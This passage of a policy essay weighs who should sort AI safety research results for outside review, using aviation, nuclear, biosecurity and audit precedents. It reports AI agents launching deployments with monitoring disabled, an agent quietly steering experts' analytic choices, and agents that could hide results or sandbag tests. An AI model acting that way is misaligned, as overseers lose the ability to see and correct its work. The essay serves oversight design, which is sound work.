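| Changes to a nuclear plant | The NRC, with a handbook that the industry drafted | The plant's engineers | The NRC, usually after the change |
| Changes to a cleared medical device | Congress and the FDA | The maker | The FDA, usually after the change |
| An AI developer's own safety framework | The developer | The developer's staff | The developer's executives or board |

The two regulators gave companies the second of the three powers and kept most of the other two. The power to overrule is weaker than it looks, because neither regulator sees most of the decisions.

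An outside panel could fairly easily write the criteria for which AI safety results are critical. It could do so without seeing confidential results or delaying any particular release, and developers could still propose wording. Choosing who should apply the criteria is harder, because that person has to judge a thousand results a month, quickly and honestly, and know enough about each one.

### The researchers who produced the result

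The people who ran an experiment usually know best which of its assumptions are shaky, and they can sort its results quickly. If sorting takes ten minutes per result, a thousand results take about 167 hours, or about one working month for one person, spread across the whole staff. The FDA gave much the same reason for letting device makers judge their own changes.

But researchers want their results to stand, and a month's wait for approval delays their project. The argument that researchers know their work best is also weaker in AI than in engineering, because an AI agent may have done the work and the person responsible for it may not understand it.

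Biologists have a similar sorting problem with dual-use research, which is useful work that people could also use to cause harm. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. The US government had helped fund both teams, but its biosecurity advisory board examined the work only after the experiments were finished and the papers were on their way to journals. The board first recommended leaving out key methods, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions.

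The government responded with rules that divide the sorting between three parties. Under the May 2024 version, the lead scientist checks whether a project uses a listed pathogen or toxin, and whether anyone could reasonably expect it to have a listed outcome, such as a virus that spreads more easily or resists treatment. If both answers are yes, a committee at the scientist's institution judges whether the research is of concern. The federal agency that funds the project then decides whether to approve it and on what terms. Projects that could create a pandemic pathogen also go to the agency's parent department. The scientist has to keep watching for listed outcomes during the work, because an experiment can have outcomes that the proposal didn't anticipate.

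The scientist therefore answers questions that a colleague could check, and someone with less at stake judges how much the answers matter. A similar split would work in the invented laboratory. Researchers would record whether a result is in a release file or changes a method of measuring safety, and someone else would apply the flip test.

But the committee belongs to an institution that wants the grant, and the rules have force only because a federal agency funds the research. They largely don't apply to privately funded biology. AI developers pay for their own research, so no outsider has a funder's leverage over them, though large customers might have some. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that governments include audit requirements in their contracts for buying AI.

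The biology rules are also in doubt. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, with stronger independent oversight, more auditing and enforcement, and a clearer scope. The order also called for suspending federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The 2024 policy is therefore useful mainly as an example of how to design such rules. A narrower version had operated since 2015, but we can't tell from it how often scientists failed to flag a project, since the projects they didn't flag got no further review.

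### A safety office inside the developer

A developer could instead assign the sorting to a separate office whose staff can see the company's secrets but don't run the experiments. Aviation has taken this idea further than any AI company.

Under Organization Designation Authorization, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, and the FAA decides which parts of the work to delegate to them. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

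In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. The new model's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system. In 2016 the company extended it to low-speed flight and increased how far it could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. The software relied on a single sensor.

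In October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings on two flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and both aircraft crashed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) put the death toll at 346, plus a diver who died during the recovery.

By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 Max certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The audit, by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established processes, but that limits in those processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA had the power to decide which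 parts of the aircraft were critical, but it used that power without a full understanding of Boeing's safety assessments, which it gained only after the first crash.

Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds. According to HeraldNet's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures*, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result "catastrophic". Four of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the slow response, but the House investigators found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Another representative raised concerns in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly, and those concerns didn't reach the FAA either.

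The test pilot's ten-second result is a good example of a decision-critical finding because it contradicted an assumption that the aircraft's safety depended on. The company did not share it outside.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, which attributed the FAA's failures to "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the pressures the House investigators found, including a race to match Airbus's new A320neo. The inspector general's audit supports the narrower point that the FAA delegated work it didn't understand well enough. Neither inquiry proves that in-house checkers usually fail. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* opens with the FAA's historically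 excellent safety record, built while delegating a great deal. The lesson is that putting knowledgeable people in a separate unit doesn't guarantee that the regulator learns what they know.

Congress kept the delegation system but gave the FAA more control over it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each member of a company's unit. Members can contact the agency directly, and the law forbids the company to interfere with their work. The agency also can't delegate the review of certain critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

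These changes haven't removed the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order in which they furloughed staff.

A safety office in an AI laboratory would need similar protections. The outside panel could approve the appointment and removal of the office's staff, and the staff could contact the panel without their managers' permission. The laboratory could set their pay independently of release dates. The office would also need a duty to report any result that contradicts an assumption in the baseline document. Under such a duty, Boeing's representatives would have had to report the ten-second test without first deciding whether it was important.

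### The AI agents

AI agents could read all 1,000 results, including the code and raw data, on the day they appear and apply the same criteria to each, which no safety office could do. They might also notice when two results from different teams depend on the same faulty grader.

If the agents have goals of their own, though, they could use the sorting to hide something. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Even agents with no hidden goals may share the blind spots of the agents that did the research. A recent experiment casts doubt on how much the obvious safeguard, having a person sign off on the agents' sorting, would help.

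The 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from the experiment in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative and had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for farmers. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

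Before making the recommendation, participants had to settle four questions of method on which experts could reasonably disagree. One was whether to measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to costs. For each question, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

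Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had assigned the agent its option, so they would have chosen it about 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

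Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in their explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's preferences.

The agent's assigned view had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, moving it by about 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). However, in an exploratory analysis, the four assigned preferences on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have shaped the conclusion mostly through the steps leading up to it.

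The study used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent was also told to take a side, which an ordinary agent isn't. But agents favor some options even without being told to. With no assigned view, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A laboratory that used one model for sorting could therefore find that the model settled most close calls in the same direction.

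Sorting results takes judgement too, particularly when staff apply the flip test. Suppose 30 of the laboratory's monthly results are close calls, and staff working alone would send half of them to the panel. If the agents lean towards keeping all 30 in the lower tier, and staff go against them only 14% of the time, the panel will receive about four results instead of 15. The rate for sorting could be quite different, since nobody has run the trial on that task.

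Written reasons wouldn't solve the problem. For each result they kept, staff could take both the decision and a fluent explanation from an agent, yet believe they had made the decision themselves. An auditor reading the file would find nothing wrong. Anthropic's experiment concerned choices with no right answer, but people also miss plain errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that couldn't have revealed it.

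*Looks Fine to Me* also describes a smaller study of 12 people, who realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible work without examining it.

A laboratory could reduce the effect by having staff record how they would sort the results before they see how the agents sorted them. Managers could also test the staff. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how often people override them. They note that companies have begun to test their AI monitors this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

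The laboratory could also let agents move a result to the upper tier but not keep one out of it. A lazy or hostile agent could then fail to flag a critical result, but it couldn't stop others from sending that result up. It could still flood the panel with trivial results, so somebody would have to cap the number that agents can send up.

### An accredited private auditor

An outside firm has no project to protect, and a firm that audits several developers would notice if one sorted its results much more leniently than the rest. Brundage and colleagues propose a system in which such firms get deep access to companies' confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company.

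Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and describe it as the peak of current practice. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 involves more confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

A panel working at level 1 couldn't safely take over sorting the results, because it would mostly be working from the developer's descriptions of them. The FAA was in this position with MCAS. At level 2, the panel could compare the descriptions with the underlying records and interview staff. An auditor also depends on the developer's continued cooperation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that in METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety dropped out of the scope partway through.

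The bigger difficulty is that a developer who chooses and pays its own auditor may drop a strict one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable firm, and make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen US accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. California approved a law on independent verification organisations in September 2026, and the FRONTIER Act would license them federally.

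The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment there published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Emissions measurements are also much easier to repeat than judgments about whether a research result matters.

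Developers could pay into a similar pool for AI audits. The money would still come from the industry, but no developer could pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. US nuclear plant operators already fund most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, and they can't choose a different regulator.

### A government body

A government body can force a developer to hand over records, keep weapons-related findings secret, and stop a release, none of which a private firm can do without legal authority. It also answers to the public, which bears much of the risk if a dangerous model gets out.

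A regulator would probably know less than the developer and work more slowly. If it sorted every result itself, it would also face the workload that tiered review is meant to avoid. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for technical expertise and agility.

Public ownership doesn't prevent capture either. After the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA retested the plane under worldwide scrutiny before letting it fly again. Even so, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests checked an assumption that had failed in the crashes. The staff also found that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review. Political pressure can push the other way, as when the government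 suspended Fable 5 without a systematic evaluation.

A government body is better suited to the powers it would use less often. It could approve the criteria, license the panel, collect the fees, and settle disputes when the developer rejects the panel's decision.

### Dividing the work in the invented laboratory

None of these candidates has the knowledge, speed and independence to hold all three powers, but a laboratory could divide the powers among them. In the version below, the panel writes the criteria and a government body approves them.

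Researchers answer the factual questions about each of the 1,000 results. Their answers identify the 300 that are in release files and perhaps another 20 that change a method or suggest a new kind of failure. AI agents read everything and can add to this list but not remove from it. If they add 30, the safety office applies the flip test and the translated nuclear criteria to all 350 before looking at the agents' recommendations. At half an hour each, that would take 175 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a month. The office sends 15 to the panel.

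The panel gets the complete list of 350 results, with a one-line description of each and the office's reason for keeping it or sending it to the panel. The panel can call up any result, and the laboratory can't rely on that result until the panel accepts it. The panel can therefore overrule a sorting decision before anyone acts on it, which the NRC and the FDA mostly can't do. The panel might have two working days to call up a result, so that the laboratory doesn't wait indefinitely.

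The list would be tempting to manipulate. A researcher could keep a result off it by answering "no" to both factual questions, and an agent could do so by choosing not to add the result. The panel would never see the 650 results left off the list unless it also sampled them.

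## How can wrongly sorted results be caught afterwards?

In the invented laboratory, about 985 of the month's 1,000 results stay in the lower tier, and the panel sees no description of 650 of them. Tiered review therefore depends on somebody checking that tier. This check requires a written reason for each sorting decision, records that nobody can change unnoticed, random sampling, and a consequence when an error is found in the sample.

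### Reasons and records

The written reason has to be specific enough that an auditor could check it and find it false. She can't check "Minor", but she can look up both facts in "No release file uses this score, and the grader is the same as last month." For most of the 650 results, an entry that short would be enough, along with the name of the person or agent who made the decision and the version of the baseline document they used.

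The laboratory would also have to keep the code, the model version and the raw outputs, so that an auditor could work out what the result depended on. US clinical laboratories, which test patients' blood and other samples, keep comparable records. They must keep the paperwork from their regular accuracy tests for at least two years, including raw data, instrument printouts and a signed statement, according to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a brochure from their regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

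It also matters when staff write down their reason for sorting a result, because they can always think of one once an auditor asks. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to weigh what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned while preparing for the audit. They also want audit material stored where nobody can tamper with it. A laboratory could likewise lock each sorting reason on the day staff write it. The agents that do the research shouldn't be able to edit these records, since they could otherwise hide results from the auditors.

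The panel can draw a fair sample only from a complete list. A nuclear plant's 24-month report leaves out everything that engineers screened out, and an AI researcher could shorten the list without lying by not calling something a result. Building the list from experiment logs and code repositories would be safer, and Bodkin and colleagues already want auditors to see those. They add that secret projects can't make much progress without large amounts of computing power, which companies track. That is less reassuring for safety research, where an important test may need very little computing power, as the agents' training runs did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

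### How many results to sample

The panel has five spare slots a month, or about 40 working hours. It can check 50 sorting decisions in that time if it spends 48 minutes on each and does not review the results themselves.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the lower-tier results are wrongly sorted and the panel draws *n* at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − *f* of being correctly sorted, so the chance that the sample contains at least one wrongly sorted result is

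1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 2%, about 20 of the 985 results are in the wrong tier. A sample of 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one of them. After three months the panel has checked 150 results, which raises the chance to about 95%.

Auditors won't recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the error rate in the formula drops from 2% to 1%, and the chance of finding an error in a sample of 50 falls to about 39%.

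| Sample | Finds an error, if auditors recognise all of them | Finds an error, if they recognise half | Contains one particular result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 15% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 30% |

The last column assumes that the panel draws the whole sample from one month's 985 results. Its figures are much lower because the panel can detect a pattern by finding any one of the 20 errors, whereas a dangerous release may depend on one specific result. Random sampling can therefore show the panel whether to trust the laboratory's sorting, but it will rarely catch the specific error that affects a particular decision.

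Even if the panel checks 150 results and finds none wrongly sorted, the error rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If auditors miss half the errors in the sample, it could be as high as about 4%.

Finding one error can help the panel find others. If a researcher kept a new grader in the lower tier because she didn't think of it as a change of method, she has probably done the same before, and the panel can search the written reasons for similar entries.

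The panel could find more errors by targeting results that are likely to have problems, such as those that no person seems to have read. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some cases this way and draw others at random, and report the two groups separately. Separate reporting is important because a targeted sample, as in NRC inspections, can't show how common errors are.

### What happens when the panel finds an error

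Clinical laboratory inspections are a model for combining a small sample with a serious consequence. A laboratory can qualify through a private accrediting body, but the federal rules on eCFR also require it to accept a government inspection if it is randomly chosen. A laboratory found not to be complying faces a full government review.

An AI laboratory's first sorting error could have a similar effect. The panel would review the misplaced result in depth, and the laboratory would pause any decision that rested on it. Staff would then recheck every other result they had sorted for the same reason. Clinical laboratories act similarly after failing an accuracy test, by reviewing patients' results from the affected period.

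An AI laboratory that repeatedly sorts one kind of result wrongly could lose the right to sort that kind itself. Similarly, a clinical laboratory that keeps failing checks on a test may have to stop offering it, and can resume only after passing two rounds of checks in a row.

But if the penalty is too harsh, staff will protect themselves by sending every result to the panel. If they sent 100 results a month instead of 15, the panel would have no time to check the lower tier. It seems better to limit the laboratory's permission to sort than to penalize the person who made the mistake, and Bodkin and colleagues would keep their audit findings out of performance reviews for a similar reason. The panel also has to be willing to impose the penalty, and the FDA's experience with devices that hospitals already depend on suggests that this gets harder with time.

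### Planting errors to see who notices

The sampling calculation depends on how many errors auditors recognise, and nobody knows that number for AI safety results. In a *seeded test*, somebody plants flaws and counts how many the reviewers find.

Reviewers of scientific papers often miss serious mistakes. Researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, says the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one or none. If the panel's auditors recognised only a third of the wrongly sorted results they checked, they would find an error in a sample of 50 about 28% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because noticing that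 a result is in a release file is probably easier than noticing a statistical mistake.

Besides testing managers with flawed proposals, Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout their agents' work. Companies would then report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step.

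Airports have used seeded tests for years. US airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fictional gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, managers check each screener's score every month and send anyone below a secret target for retraining. But in the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent in no scores. Some new machines had software that was incompatible with the test, some older machines needed staff to upload the scores by hand, and headquarters had no process for identifying which airports hadn't sent theirs. GAO has since marked its recommendation on the missing data as implemented.

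These images test only one step. In 2015 government testers tried to get forbidden items through real checkpoints, and the inspector general reported failures of technology, procedure and people, according to a U.S. House hearing transcript. An AI laboratory that tested only its safety office could also miss failures elsewhere, because the office might sort every planted result correctly while researchers kept real ones off its list.

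Clinical laboratories receive test samples with known contents, usually three times a year. They must handle these samples exactly like patients' samples and may not send them to another laboratory. But the staff know which samples are tests, so the results tend to look better than the laboratory's routine work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they would measure an ordinary sample only once.

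The Houston Forensic Science Center hides tests among real police work, in addition to its usual open tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it set up the programme. For the firearms section, a separate quality division prepares mock cases equal to about 5% of the normal caseload. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first 51 of these. Examiners never matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun and never ruled out the right one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer.

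The section's rules allowed inconclusive answers, and some of the evidence was deliberately poor. But a reviewer could avoid every recorded error by always answering "unclear". Similarly, a safety office could catch every planted flaw by sending every result to the panel, so the test should also count how many trivial results the office sends.

For the invented laboratory, suppose the panel plants 20 decision-critical results, written to look routine, among the 350 that the safety office sorts in a month. The office sends up 14 of them and misses six, or 30%. If it misses real decision-critical results at the same rate, the 15 real ones it sent up are 70% of the total. The total would then be about 21, with about six still in the lower tier.

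This estimate is rough because only 20 results were planted. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would mean between two and 18 missed results. The estimate also assumes that all 15 were really critical and that the planted results were as hard to recognise as real ones. The panel can discard the planted results when they arrive, so they don't use up review slots, but it needs a careful list of them so that an invented finding doesn't end up in a real release file.

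### Asking people to explain the work

A seeded test measures reviewers' alertness but doesn't show whether anyone understands the real research. Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to check that.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They don't all have to know everything, as long as at least one person can answer each important question. The depth that auditors expect depends on the subject:

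| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its research decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does |

The limited standard is there because nobody in the industry can fully explain a large model's behaviour.

Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps left by somebody who has quit, and sets a deadline for closing them. One serious gap in a central part of the work is enough for a failure. After a failure, the pause on dependent releases also covers internal use and lasts until the auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problem. If the team doesn't hold the meeting in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. An appeal doesn't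 lift the restrictions. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. The team leader says the software ignores test runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The team fails because a version could have won on tests it never finished, and nobody knows whether that has happened.

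In the other case, an engineer saw a six-point swing on a benchmark, reran the test and reported the second result. He can list possible causes of the swing but can't justify leaving out the first run. His team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and where his reasoning is weak.

As the second case shows, a team can pass even if its result is wrong and a release depends on it. Auditors could use the meeting to check the sorting by asking which decisions rest on the result. If nobody at the meeting knew, the team could hardly have judged whether the result was decision-critical.

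Bodkin and colleagues found the decline in human review by studying code changes in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level for changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. Among accounts that merge hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to 20%.

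Most of the drop in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. Comments per reviewed change fell much less, from about 1.4 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, based on the paper's totals. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the high-volume accounts' review rate fell only to about 44%. People can also review more or less closely than their comments show, and public projects may not resemble work inside a leading AI company. Still, each line of code now seems to get less human attention, which makes it riskier to assume that a colleague has already checked a lower-tier result.

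No company has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours each. One audit would need more than the panel's five spare slots, so the panel could run one only occasionally, perhaps on work that a random check had already given it reason to doubt.

### When the check comes too late

All of these checks happen after the laboratory has started using a result. If it has already published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, an auditor who finds the mistake a month later can't get them back or undo any harm the model has done.

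One option is to delay the decision while the research continues. The laboratory could use lower-tier results immediately to plan experiments or improve its tests, but it could not release a model until the panel had checked a sample of the results supporting the release. Nuclear plants may likewise install some modifications while they wait for approval.

The panel could also raise the sampling rate before major decisions. Bodkin and colleagues propose alerting auditors to upcoming releases, which would give the panel time to prepare. The invented release file contains 300 results, of which ten have already gone to the panel. If one of the other 290 is wrongly sorted, a sample of 50 has a 17% chance of including it, and a sample of 150 has a 52% chance. At 48 minutes each, 150 checks would take 15 working days. Checking all 290 would take 29 days, and the auditors might still not recognise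 the critical result.

The replies work less well when research and decisions are hard to separate. If agents use a finding about training methods to train the next model the same afternoon, the laboratory can't delay one without delaying the other. It would have to either treat such findings as decision-critical from the start, or keep the new model away from users and further research until the panel had reviewed the findings.

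The laboratory could wait longer before making decisions that are harder to reverse. It might offer a model to a few hundred testers after a sample of 50, since it can switch off their access, but it could wait the full 29 days before publishing the weights.

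## Can outside reviewers give a sound answer in time?

A laboratory that holds back a release for review benefits only if the reviewers find errors its own staff missed, and find them in time to matter. The best evidence on both points comes from advisory reviews, whose verdicts the developer could ignore.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the fullest account of such a review. Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and model testing each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some, it was their first safety case.

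The reviewers saw little that the public couldn't. They worked from the published paper, Google DeepMind's safety framework and the model's published description. The company clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might fail. Each person first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the others. Later the team made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the developer had not justified deployment.

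The reviewers' most damaging finding concerned Google DeepMind's claim that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm, which the whole case depended on. The claim assumed that ordinary oversight already stops human employees from causing such harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or data to support this assumption, and they offered counter-examples in which nobody needed to be stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

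Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike loss was above it, and one such case is enough to show that the company had assumed this step without establishing it. The reviewers also noted that the company hadn't ruled out sandbagging, the possibility that the model deliberately did badly on the tests.

The review would have reduced the safety case to a much narrower claim, that the model did badly on the tasks in the tests. The safety case's diagram claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", though in the text this mostly referred to harm through scheming. A panel with the power of prior approval could have insisted on the narrower claim. But these reviewers responded once to a published paper, and there was no second round in which Google DeepMind had to narrow or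 defend its claim.

They were also too late. Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025 and expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the review is dated 27 April 2026. Even if the team had started on the day of publication, three months of work would have used up most of that period.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's claims several times, usually with better access. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, covering both the 11 February version and the 3 March revision. METR also updated its May review but kept its verdict against the February risk report.

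In October, Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

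The reviewers' reason matters as much as their verdict. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, that finding is little evidence that its successor will be safe. A laboratory that recorded only "outside reviewers agree that risk is low" would keep relying on that conclusion after the reason for it no longer held.

In its November assessment, METR examined a narrower question in more depth, asking how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

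Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

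The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She could be wrong if the company's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which METR thought possible.

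In August, Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The outside reviewers showed that "less than two" gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its own limit, although they hadn't found a false measurement.

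After eleven weeks of work inside the company, the answer could still have fallen on either side of the threshold. A panel that had to approve or reject the claim would need a rule for results that are too close to call, such as treating a threshold as crossed unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

### What the reviewers couldn't show or check

The evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. When the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give Parliament the missing material either (White, 2026). She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

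Redaction would do less harm under prior approval, since the panel would see the evidence before deciding. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel had been careful unless a second body with the same access sometimes repeated its work.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic removed the check on computing power for safety from the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could only disclose the removal. A panel with prior-approval power could refuse to accept a result until it got the data, which is probably the biggest practical difference between approval and advice. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

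Outside review can help before the reviewers have read anything. Gathering material for METR brought the fourth break-in to light, and Anthropic then searched much more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff scanned 481 million transcripts and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the scan flagged. They found no further incidents of similar severity.

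All these reviewers were good at finding claims that went further than the evidence, but they tested much less often whether the evidence itself was right. The team that reviewed the safety case didn't rerun Google DeepMind's tests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models in its November work. A review of this kind could easily miss a hidden bug in one of the invented laboratory's experiments.

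### How long review takes

| Review | Time |
|---|---|
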